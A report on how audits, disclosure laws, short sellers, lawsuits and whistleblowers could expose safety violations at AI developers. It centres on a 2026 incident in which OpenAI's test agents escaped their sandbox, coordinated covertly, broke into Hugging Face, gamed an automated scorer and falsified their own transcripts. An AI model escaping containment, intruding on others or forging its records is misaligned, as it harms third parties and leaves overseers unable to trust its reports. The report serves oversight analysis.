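# Audits, short sellers, class actions and whistleblower rewards as checks on safety violations at AI companies

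## What counts as a safety violation, and why do outsiders struggle to see one?

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Their own staff run the safety tests, read the logs and decide when a model is ready. Regulators, customers and investors learn about the dangers mostly from what the companies publish. The leading developers have also made promises in safety frameworks, documents that set out how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks. Since January 2026, California law has required the largest developers to follow theirs.

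Several kinds of outside pressure could expose a broken promise and make it expensive. Independent auditors can examine a company's records, and governments can pay insiders who report wrongdoing. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, can look for problems that other investors have missed. Injured people and shareholders can sue, and a court can then order the company to hand over documents. A developer that loses its reputation for care can also lose customers to rivals. All of these pressures have a much longer history in other industries than in AI.

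A company commits a safety violation when it breaks a safety law, breaks its own safety framework or misleads the public. It may, for example, break the law by not disclosing an incident that a statute requires it to report, or break its framework by launching a model without a test it had promised to run. It may mislead the public by praising its monitoring when its engineers know the monitoring fails. Dangerous conduct that no law, framework or public statement rules out is an unregulated danger rather than a violation. An auditor or a journalist can describe an unregulated danger, but fines, rewards and most lawsuits require a violation.

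### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents running inside OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a program in which a model plans and carries out a task by itself. These agents were working through ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure their full ability. It had also placed the agents in a sandbox, an environment that should have had no open route to the internet.

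The sandbox had a weak point in Artifactory, a service that agents could use to fetch software packages. According to the technical report OpenAI published the following month, agents began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory in May, and by May 26 some had used a flaw in it to get online. An internal team noticed around then. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. After Artifactory crashed, another alert on July 5 led responders to discover that agents had administrator-level control of it. OpenAI blocked the routes it had found and restarted its hacking tests on July 7.

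The next day, agents got back on the internet through a different flaw. Between July 11 and July 13 they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server processes and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face caught the intrusion without OpenAI's help and announced it on July 16. On July 17 OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data. Another alert came on July 19. On July 20, nine days after the compromise began, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored elsewhere, and the company worked out that the attacker was its own software. OpenAI told the public on July 21.

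OpenAI then let three outside researchers, two from the AI evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, work on its premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported about 1,200 agents on the message board, all of them supposedly isolated from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Because of a fault in the test, many had received impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer. The researchers concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

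The most awkward finding for outsiders checking an AI company is that the agents falsified their own records. They wrongly expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so they developed a way to run one command while the transcript showed another. METR found this in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. Every case it saw was a small trial, but it could not rule out having missed larger ones.

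METR has strong evidence of what the agents did, from over a thousand transcripts and the message board itself. It has little evidence on whether OpenAI had been careless, because the two agreed to leave the safeguards, the company's own investigation and its planned repairs out of scope. OpenAI also set the dates, June 26 to July 13, and could redact non-public information, although METR stated that no unexplained redaction mattered to its conclusions. The researchers also wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their judgment calls in drafting.

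### What the law makes companies disclose

California, New York and Illinois have passed very similar laws on frontier AI. The heaviest duties apply to a "large frontier developer", a company that trains models with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with its affiliates, earns over $500 million a year. The comparison below draws on California's statute as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the amended New York text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and a law firm's summary of the Illinois law, Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The New York start date comes from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by Pozza, Scott and White.

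| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits a year later |
| Safety framework | Publish it, follow it, review it yearly | Same | Same |
| Report on each new model | By the day of release | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that one occurred | Same as New York |
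| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Who enforces these duties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

The model report summarizes the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. California and New York also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the company made them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. In all three states, a company that fails to follow its own framework breaks the law and can face a penalty.

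Only the attorneys general can bring these penalty cases. The New York law expressly creates no private right to sue over a breach, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois attorney general's authority as exclusive. If a state's attorney general lacks the staff, evidence or political will to bring a case, nobody else can bring one under the statute.

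The public will see less of this material than the table suggests. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law. Starting in January 2027, the public will instead get an annual summary with the details anonymized and pooled. New York will publish similar summaries from 2028, and Illinois from 2029. An investor could read every summary and still not know which company had lost control of a model. Companies may also redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided they describe the reason and keep the full version for five years.

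Observers disagree about how much verification California's SB 53 provides. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from an advocacy group, argued that the law has no systematic way to check compliance and leaves enforcement to press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe the same law as trusting companies to disclose and empowering government to verify what they disclose, but accept that the state still has to improve how it assesses models and make sure it receives enough information on serious incidents. ARI's description fits the disclosure rules better. Those rules require California's Office of Emergency Services to review the incident reports that companies submit, but give it no routine right to inspect a laboratory or rerun a test.

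### Was the break-in a violation?

The duty to report under SB 53, California's AI law, covers critical safety incidents, which the law defines in four ways. Two require death or bodily injury, from stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or from a loss of control. Another requires harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of causing over $1 billion in damage. Nothing known about the Hugging Face attack comes close to those thresholds. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law did not require OpenAI to tell the state, and that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

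That reading omits the rest of the definition, which covers a model that deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The exclusion for evaluations applies only to tests designed to elicit that behavior, and ExploitGym was a test of hacking skill. Agents that falsify their own transcripts may therefore qualify. But METR found that the agents' stated reasoning about transcripts always concerned the automated scorer and never the people at OpenAI, and lawyers could argue at length over whether fooling a scorer counts as subverting the developer's monitoring. The duty to report is therefore uncertain, and a company that wants to stay quiet has a reasonable argument for doing so.

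The deadlines also have a weakness. California's 15 days run from discovery, so the deadline never starts to run if a company fails to notice an incident, or notices it but misreads it, as OpenAI's staff did in June. The New York and Illinois wording is stricter because it counts from when a company learns facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

It is even harder for an outsider to judge whether OpenAI broke its own framework. The relevant decisions would be the advice on June 27 to let the run continue and the restart on July 7. The public knows of both because OpenAI described them, after another company had already announced a break-in. In an earlier dispute, no victim came forward. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in February 2026 a watchdog said OpenAI's latest model release had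 violated SB 53, and that the company denied it. In a case like that, outsiders can compare published documents but cannot see what the company's staff tested or decided.

A charge of misleading the public depends on what the company knew when it spoke. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI over the incident in November 2026, alleges that the company assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight while ignoring or missing signs of escape. OpenAI states in its report that the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped the significance of the agents' message board in early July. If that is right, the company may have missed some signs rather than ignored them, and some of its statements may have been wrong but honest. Only internal messages could settle whether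 they were.

Much of the danger was probably unregulated. OpenAI had trained an experimental model to be unusually persistent and to work with other agents, then tested its hacking ability with the filters off. No state disclosure law prohibited this. OpenAI also didn't owe the public a report on that model, which did most of the damage, because the duty arises when a company makes a model available to third parties, and OpenAI never meant to release this one. Under SB 53, companies must send the state a confidential summary of any risk assessment for models in internal use, normally every three months.

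A company's silence is therefore hard to interpret. KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, and that this did not mean other developers had none. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had by then documented dozens of further incidents across all the major AI companies. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* reports that OpenAI adopted a voluntary policy in September of disclosing such events "even when significance is uncertain". A company with such a policy will look worse than a competitor that has the same accidents and says nothing.

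### When does a violation pay?

An outside check needs four things: someone who has the information, a motive for that person to act on it, a credible channel to people who will believe the evidence and can use it, and a consequence the company wants to avoid. Hugging Face had the first three in July, with its own server logs, customers to warn and a public blog. The consequence came later, in a state lawsuit against OpenAI. Agents also seized administrator control of parts of OpenAI's internal systems that July. No outside company had logs of that, and the public learned of it from OpenAI.

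Information, motive and channel together determine how likely a violation is to be exposed. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone willing to consider speaking learns of a violation, a 40% chance that this person then decides to act, and a 50% chance that the evidence then convinces anyone. The probability of exposure is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%. Because the probabilities are multiplied, a low value for any one of them makes exposure unlikely.

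The consequence enters through a simple condition. Write G for what a company gains from a violation, p for the probability of exposure and F for the penalty if exposure comes. The violation pays when

G > p × F.

Suppose a company can earn an extra $50 million by skipping a promised test and launching a model a week early. With a 10% chance of exposure and a $1 million fine, the expected penalty is $100,000, far less than the gain. The fine would have to reach $500 million to cancel the profit at that probability.

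More channels help if they are independent. If an auditor, a whistleblower program and a short seller each catch 10% of violations, and each works from separate evidence, the chance that all three miss one is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. Together they catch 27%, and the penalty needed to cancel a $50 million gain falls to about $185 million. If all three depend on the same engineer's willingness to talk, they catch the same 10%, and the second and third channels add nothing. Real arrangements fall somewhere in between, and after the July attack they were closer to depending on a single source. METR worked from transcripts that OpenAI supplied. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that the state's count of more than 80 losses of control also came from OpenAI. Hugging Face's logs were the main evidence that OpenAI did not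 control.

Even a company certain to be caught would not be deterred by a $1 million fine if it stood to gain $50 million from the violation. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $128,000 a minute, so a $1 million fine equals roughly eight minutes of revenue, and New York's $3 million cap for repeat violations equals 23 minutes. New York originally set its maximums at $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, but even $30 million would have been less than four hours of Anthropic's revenue. An attorney general might charge many violations at once, and revenue overstates what a company can spare, but neither point makes up for fines this small.

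The condition also assumes that someone makes the calculation. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone there chose to let agents attack another company; staff saw warnings and underestimated them. Penalties affect failures like this earlier and less directly, by influencing how much a company spends on monitoring and how readily it stops a test.

If the statutory fines are this small, any serious deterrent has to come from other sources, such as court orders, damages, lost customers or a falling share price. A 1% fall in the value of a company worth $1 trillion costs its shareholders $10 billion, ten thousand times California's maximum fine for one violation. But a falling share price only threatens developers whose shares trade publicly. Google (through its parent, Alphabet) and Meta have been listed for years. SpaceX, which owns the business of the AI developer xAI, is also listed,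 and Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026. OpenAI is still private, so its agents could break into another company in July with no public share price to fall in response.

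## Who has exposed corporate wrongdoing in other industries?

Auditors, short sellers, investors' lawyers and informants have had decades to catch wrongdoing at large US companies, so researchers can count how often each exposed it first. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) does this for alleged frauds at large companies between 1996 and 2004. During that period, the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom collapsed in accounting scandals. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which gave auditors and boards more duties before anyone had measured how much fraud these groups caught.

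### Who came first in 216 alleged frauds

The researchers started with securities class actions, which are lawsuits on behalf of all the investors who bought shares at an allegedly inflated price. US law firms file these suits almost automatically when a share price drops sharply, so a large fraud rarely surfaces without one. A Stanford database listed 2,171 suits, of which 501 involved US companies with at least $750 million in assets. The researchers narrowed these 501 to 216 by removing suits that judges had dismissed, suits that settled for less than $3 million, and suits in which management was not the alleged wrongdoer or could not have foreseen the bad news. Companies almost always settle such suits without admitting anything, so some of the 216 may have involved gross negligence or honest mistakes rather than fraud.

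The researchers read about 800 news articles on each case to find out who first exposed it. The press celebrated the executive Sherron Watkins as the Enron whistleblower, but the researchers credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*. Short sellers were harder to identify because they prefer to hide their part in spreading bad news, so the researchers credited them whenever short positions in the three months before the exposure were more than three standard deviations higher than in the year before. This rule raised the number of cases credited to short sellers from 5 to 22, so most of those credits are inferred from trading data.

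In 64 cases the company's own management or board revealed the problem. Outsiders and employees exposed the other 152:

| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share of cases | Share weighted by fines and settlements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Journalists and other media | 20 | 13.2% | 23.5% |
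| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 10 | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% | 3.5% |

Employees had no official role in checking the accounts, but they exposed 26 frauds, as many as auditors and the federal securities regulator (the SEC) combined. Law firms exposed only five. Their suits usually followed someone else's discovery, although a suit can still punish a fraud and make the first accusation more credible.

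Dyck and colleagues explain this pattern by access to information and by motive. Employees, industry regulators and analysts learn a lot about a company through their ordinary work, while a short seller or a lawyer has to search without knowing where to look. In the researchers' statistical model, a direct financial motive made a group 23 percentage points more likely to be the one that exposed a fraud, and a possible career benefit added 11.5 points. Lack of inside access lowered the likelihood by 15 points, but this effect faded when the researchers gave more weight to the costliest frauds. They concluded that people will make the effort to investigate when the stakes are high enough. The effect sizes are rough because the researchers sorted only ten broad groups into these categories by hand.

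Health care offers a sharper test of whether money motivates whistleblowers. Under the qui tam rule, someone who reports a fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep 15 to 30% of the money recovered. Health care companies bill the government heavily, so their employees have a much better chance of this reward. Employees exposed 7 of the 17 health care frauds (41%), compared with 19 of the 135 in other industries (14%). The rewards did not seem to encourage weak accusations, since a smaller share of suits ended in dismissal or a small settlement in health care than in other industries. The gap also remained after the researchers allowed for regulation and for how hierarchical each industry was. But the health care figure depends on seven cases, and with two fewer it would have been 29%.

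Employees needed a strong motive to speak up because the consequences for them were so severe. Among those whose names became public, 82% lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed. Sarbanes-Oxley added protection against dismissal, but the employees' share of exposures fell from 18% to 13% afterwards. That fall may be due to chance, since there were only five employee cases after the law, but there is no sign that protection alone brought more people forward. Auditors' share rose from 6% to 24% after the rules changed their duties and risks.

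### How much fraud stays hidden

A count of exposed frauds leaves out those nobody caught. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimated how much fraud goes uncaught by studying the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, which had also audited about a fifth of large listed US companies. Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to look for problems before signing the accounts. Journalists and short sellers also searched these companies for similar frauds. The researchers compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, counting misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003.

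Their calculation needs two assumptions. Before the collapse, Andersen's clients must have committed fraud as often as other companies did, and the extra scrutiny must then have exposed all of it. The rate of exposed fraud in any group equals the rate of fraud multiplied by the share caught. If both groups had the same rate of fraud, and the share caught among former Andersen clients was 100%, then

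share normally caught = exposed rate at other companies ÷ exposed rate at former Andersen clients.

For example, excluding clerical errors, the published totals work out to 51 restatements (corrections to accounts a company has already published) among the former Andersen clients (14.4%) and 117 among the others (4.9%). Dividing 4.9 by 14.4 gives 34%. The same calculation gave 29% for frauds that auditors had exposed, 47% for securities class actions and 52% for SEC enforcement cases. The researchers' best estimate, which pools the restatements with the auditor-exposed frauds, is that those watching companies normally catch about 33% of cases, with a 95% confidence interval of 24 to 45%.

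The extra scrutiny probably missed some frauds, in which case normal scrutiny catches less than a third. The share would be higher if Andersen's clients were unusually dishonest, but Dyck and colleagues checked eight measures of misconduct from before the collapse and found no significant excess among those clients. They also repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006 and found no significant difference between the groups. However, the figure for auditor-exposed frauds comes from only 21 cases, seven of them at former Andersen clients, and a nervous new auditor may have insisted on corrections that another would have let pass. One third is still a sensible central guess for accounting misconduct.

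In an average year, about 3.4% of large companies were committing a securities fraud that someone later exposed. Dividing by 0.33, the estimated share of frauds that are exposed, suggests that about 10% were committing one at all. Earlier research that the study draws on found that an exposed fraud costs a company about a quarter of its share value, so a one-in-three chance of exposure means an expected loss of about 8%. Many managers own only a small part of the company, however, so they can collect the gain (G in the condition G > p × F) while other shareholders bear most of the penalty (F). A larger penalty on an AI company may therefore do little to deter an executive whose bonus or reputation depends on the next launch.

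### How outsiders caught Volkswagen

Volkswagen's diesel fraud came to light because outsiders tested its cars' emissions. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, had found that diesel cars in Europe were polluting heavily on the road. Its staff suspected that European tests were too weak and wanted to know whether diesels sold under stricter US rules were cleaner. They commissioned researchers at West Virginia University to test a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5.

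Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* describes how a team tested the emissions of two Volkswagens and a BMW. The Volkswagens passed on a dynamometer, a kind of treadmill for cars. The team then fitted the cars with portable sensors and drove them between Southern California and Seattle. On the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and the Passat 5 to 20 times, while the BMW averaged at or below the limit.

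According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, Volkswagen engineers began designing the engine in 2006 and found that they could not meet US emission limits with a car that enough people would buy. They wrote software that recognized the official test, whose driving pattern the government had published, and turned up the emission controls only during the test. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) certified the cars based on test results and technical descriptions that Volkswagen supplied, and the agency's own spot checks did not reveal the problem.

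The university team presented its results at a San Diego conference in March 2014. *How Could Volkswagen's Top Engineers Not Have Known?* recounts that the team did not name the cars, but that specialists could work out the brand. The ICCT gave the results to the EPA and California's air regulator, and alerted Volkswagen to a possible problem. Slides from the university's emissions center, CAFEE (2019), reproduce an email in which Volkswagen's head of US environmental compliance told a colleague, "It should first be decided whether we are honest." For the next 18 months, Volkswagen employees gave the regulators false technical explanations. California ran its own tests and asked increasingly specific questions, and in September 2015 the company admitted what it had done. Its US settlements and penalties came to about $20 billion by January 2017.

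The university's measurements showed that something was wrong, but regulators had to establish the cause. Regulators could demand answers, and no car can go on sale in the United States without the EPA's certificate. AI companies need no such certificate, and no law sets a numerical limit that an outsider could show they had exceeded.

Outsiders can still test a released AI model much as the university tested the Jetta, for example by checking whether it refuses the requests that the company says it refuses. They cannot check whether staff read the monitoring alerts, or examine a model that the company uses only internally, such as the one behind most of the damage at Hugging Face. They also cannot be sure that a model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to cheat on tests, but OpenAI's agents worked out for themselves how to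 put false commands in their transcripts. A developer can also change a model between tests, much as Volkswagen in 2014 sent out a software update that made the cheating more effective and told customers that it improved their cars.

### How far the findings apply to AI companies

Some AI safety violations would also be securities fraud. In about 35% of the violations in the 1996–2004 sample, the company had not disclosed another breach of the law. The auction house Sotheby's, for instance, had not told shareholders that much of its revenue depended on price-fixing. A listed AI developer that concealed a serious breach of California's SB 53 from its investors might fit the same pattern.

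Inside access probably matters at AI companies too, since engineers see skipped tests and dismissed alerts in the course of their work. The sample includes a few comparable cases. George Galatis, an engineer at the power company Northeast Utilities, encountered management's misconduct while trying to maintain safety standards. His co-workers turned away from him, and he later said he would not blow the whistle again. At the airline America West, unionized maintenance workers exposed the problem.

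The estimate that a third of frauds come to light is much harder to apply to safety violations at AI companies. The auditors who replaced Andersen were examining accounts and would seldom have discovered price-fixing, let alone a missing safety test. Accountants also work with detailed rules, and the figures must eventually agree with invoices and bank balances, so a company that invents a sale will have to explain why the customer never paid. If a company skips a safety test and the model causes no visible harm, it may have nothing to explain, and even experts who learn of the omission may disagree about whether the test was necessary.

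The AI industry also lacks some of the people who exposed frauds elsewhere. Industry regulators found 13% of the cases in the first study, and they often had legal powers to demand information. California's emergency services office does not routinely have such powers over AI laboratories. The studies cover only listed companies, so OpenAI could not have appeared in either sample. The first study also includes only cases that led to a shareholder suit, so it would have left out a violation that investors ignored.

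AI companies, however, attract intense press attention, and journalists exposed almost a quarter of the frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied, weighted by cost. A dramatic violation known to dozens of employees may therefore be more likely to come out than the average accounting fraud. Exposing a smaller breach, such as a company running its promised tests on an earlier version of the model than the one it released, would help few reporters' careers. The researchers doubted that the press could police small, technical violations in any industry.

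## What does an outside audit of an AI company examine?

Reporters are unlikely to pursue a small breach, such as a company running promised tests on an outdated version of a model. An auditor who could compare the test logs with the release records would have a good chance of noticing it.

People use the word "audit" for several kinds of work. Testing a model means setting it tasks, such as breaking into a practice network, and recording what it can do. Checking compliance means comparing a company's conduct with a law or with its own safety framework, which requires records of its decisions as well as access to the model. Verifying a claim means finding out whether something the company has said is true, for example that it monitors all its internal agents. The July break-in at Hugging Face began during a model test, which showed that the agents were skilled at hacking. But the failures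 were in the sandbox and in how staff responded to alerts, and an outsider who only tested models would not have examined either.

### A proposal for auditing the whole company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the fullest plan for such audits. Its 48 authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organizations that could carry out audits, so some have a stake in the proposal. Under the plan, auditors would use non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and to judge its practices against outside standards. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by the AI, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to chatbots.

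Brundage and colleagues argue that the auditor should examine the company as a whole, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. An accurate audit of one system can still give a false impression of the company. The flagship chatbot may be well controlled while a riskier model runs internally, as at OpenAI in July, when an unreleased model did most of the damage. A company can also change a filter or give a model a new tool the week after the audit. Components that are safe separately can be unsafe together. OpenAI's agents, for example, were supposed to be isolated from one another but shared a service for fetching software packages. Strong security around a public product is of little use if thieves can copy the model's weights from a poorly guarded training cluster and run them without the filters.

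Auditors would need far more access than a customer has. They would test versions of the model with the safeguards switched off, to learn the worst it could do if the safeguards failed. They would read incident reports, meeting notes and decision logs, and interview staff. They would also need records of how the company used its computing power, since a large amount of unexplained computing could point to an undisclosed training run.

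Companies have good reason to worry about leaks. METR's *Updates* page records two security incidents there in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on company premises or on monitored devices, under confidentiality agreements. The test environment should also keep the company from watching the auditor's tests, so that it can't prepare its models for them. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should hold the refusal against it, as financial auditors already do.

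### How much each level of audit can establish

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. A higher level requires the auditor to take less on trust.

| Level | Time and rough cost | Main access | What it can find | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model; written statements by the company; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
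| AAL-2 | Several months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the workings of key systems; samples of logs; decision records; interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; broken policies in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models; relevant staff and internal safety messages; continuous monitoring | Most concealment and corner-cutting; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring tools; collusion; compromised hardware |
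| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs; short-notice inspections; several independent audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |

At the two lower levels, the auditor assumes that the company is not actively lying. An AAL-1 auditor accepts most of what staff say, and so would probably not notice if the company had tested the wrong version of its model. An AAL-2 auditor would repeat a sample of the company's tests and compare statistical signatures of the audited and released models, which should catch an accidental mix-up. Detecting falsified records would usually require an AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit.

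The July incident shows how much the audit level matters. An AAL-1 audit of OpenAI's public products would not have covered the sandbox. At AAL-2, the auditor could have read about earlier incidents and interviewed the staff who let the run continue, but only if the audit sampled that team, and probably months later. An AAL-3 auditor with continuous access to safety messages might have seen the June 27 alert the same day, but may not have understood it any better than OpenAI's own staff did.

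The agents' falsified transcripts raise a different problem. The levels are ranked mainly by how well they cope with a dishonest company, whereas in July the software deceived an automated scorer and left false records for everyone else. Brundage and colleagues recognize that a model may mislead its testers, and they would have AAL-2 auditors look for sandbagging, which is deliberately poor performance on a test. But an honest company can hand over a false log without knowing it, so an auditor needs evidence the agents had no way to alter.

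In January 2026, the researchers thought AAL-1 was already achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if heavy investment began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The cost estimates are very uncertain, but money is unlikely to be the obstacle for the largest companies. Finding enough qualified auditors and persuading companies to let them in will probably be harder.

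### What METR could see at Anthropic

Outside reviewers used to get much less access. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR asked people not to describe its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude as audits. It said the work consisted of informal pilots or research collaborations, was done under nondisclosure agreements, and provided no meaningful oversight.

METR's work at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 went much deeper. METR tried to find out how much faster the company's models were improving, how much of the speedup came from using AI to do the research, and whether anything was likely to slow progress down. Faster progress leaves less time to find and fix dangers before the next model arrives. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic supplied internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August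 to late October.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's description of the data it received, which included test scores for unreleased models, records of computing use, staff surveys, and internal documents on research that AI had done by itself. METR also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic kept particularly sensitive topics out of the interviews and in a few cases withheld relevant information.

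METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The public evidence includes Anthropic's combined index of test scores. Since October 2025, the index had grown at an estimated 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the current speed-up to AI, with significant uncertainty.

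Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether METR's conclusions depended on the missing material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

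Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. This is a serious argument, and it applies beyond this report, since the most telling evidence about an AI company will often be useful to competitors. But a reader cannot tell whether a redaction protects a research method or the company's reputation. Brundage and colleagues would publish a summary and give the complete report to the company's board and, in some cases, to a regulator. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should obtain the full version, by subpoena if necessary.

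### Checking a company's public statement

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how they differed. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

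METR judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL reported. The public wording was literally consistent with the company's best estimate, and California's SB 53 has a good-faith exception, so it would be hard to prove that the statement was misleading under that law. But a reader would naturally have taken "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean well below 2, and only someone with both documents could have pointed this out.

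Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, "based on what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had observed. Anthropic had already promised its own analysis, so METR's review may not have prompted this statement.

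A reviewer can catch a weak argument with much less access. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that the corresponding section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the company relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse to provide much evidence about the overall risk. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's report drew heavily on non-public evidence, only some of which METR had seen.

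The terms of these reviews vary widely, even at one company. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Reviewers who see only a company's report can judge whether the report's conclusions follow from the stated facts, but they cannot check those facts. Anthropic has since announced a program that embeds outside evaluators and gives them more access.

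### Reviews at other developers

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a comparable pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk of AI agents used inside these companies starting to operate outside the companies' control. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise. METR's later experience at Anthropic therefore does not mean that every deep review ends up mostly hidden, because a study of what makes research faster contains an unusual number of trade secrets.

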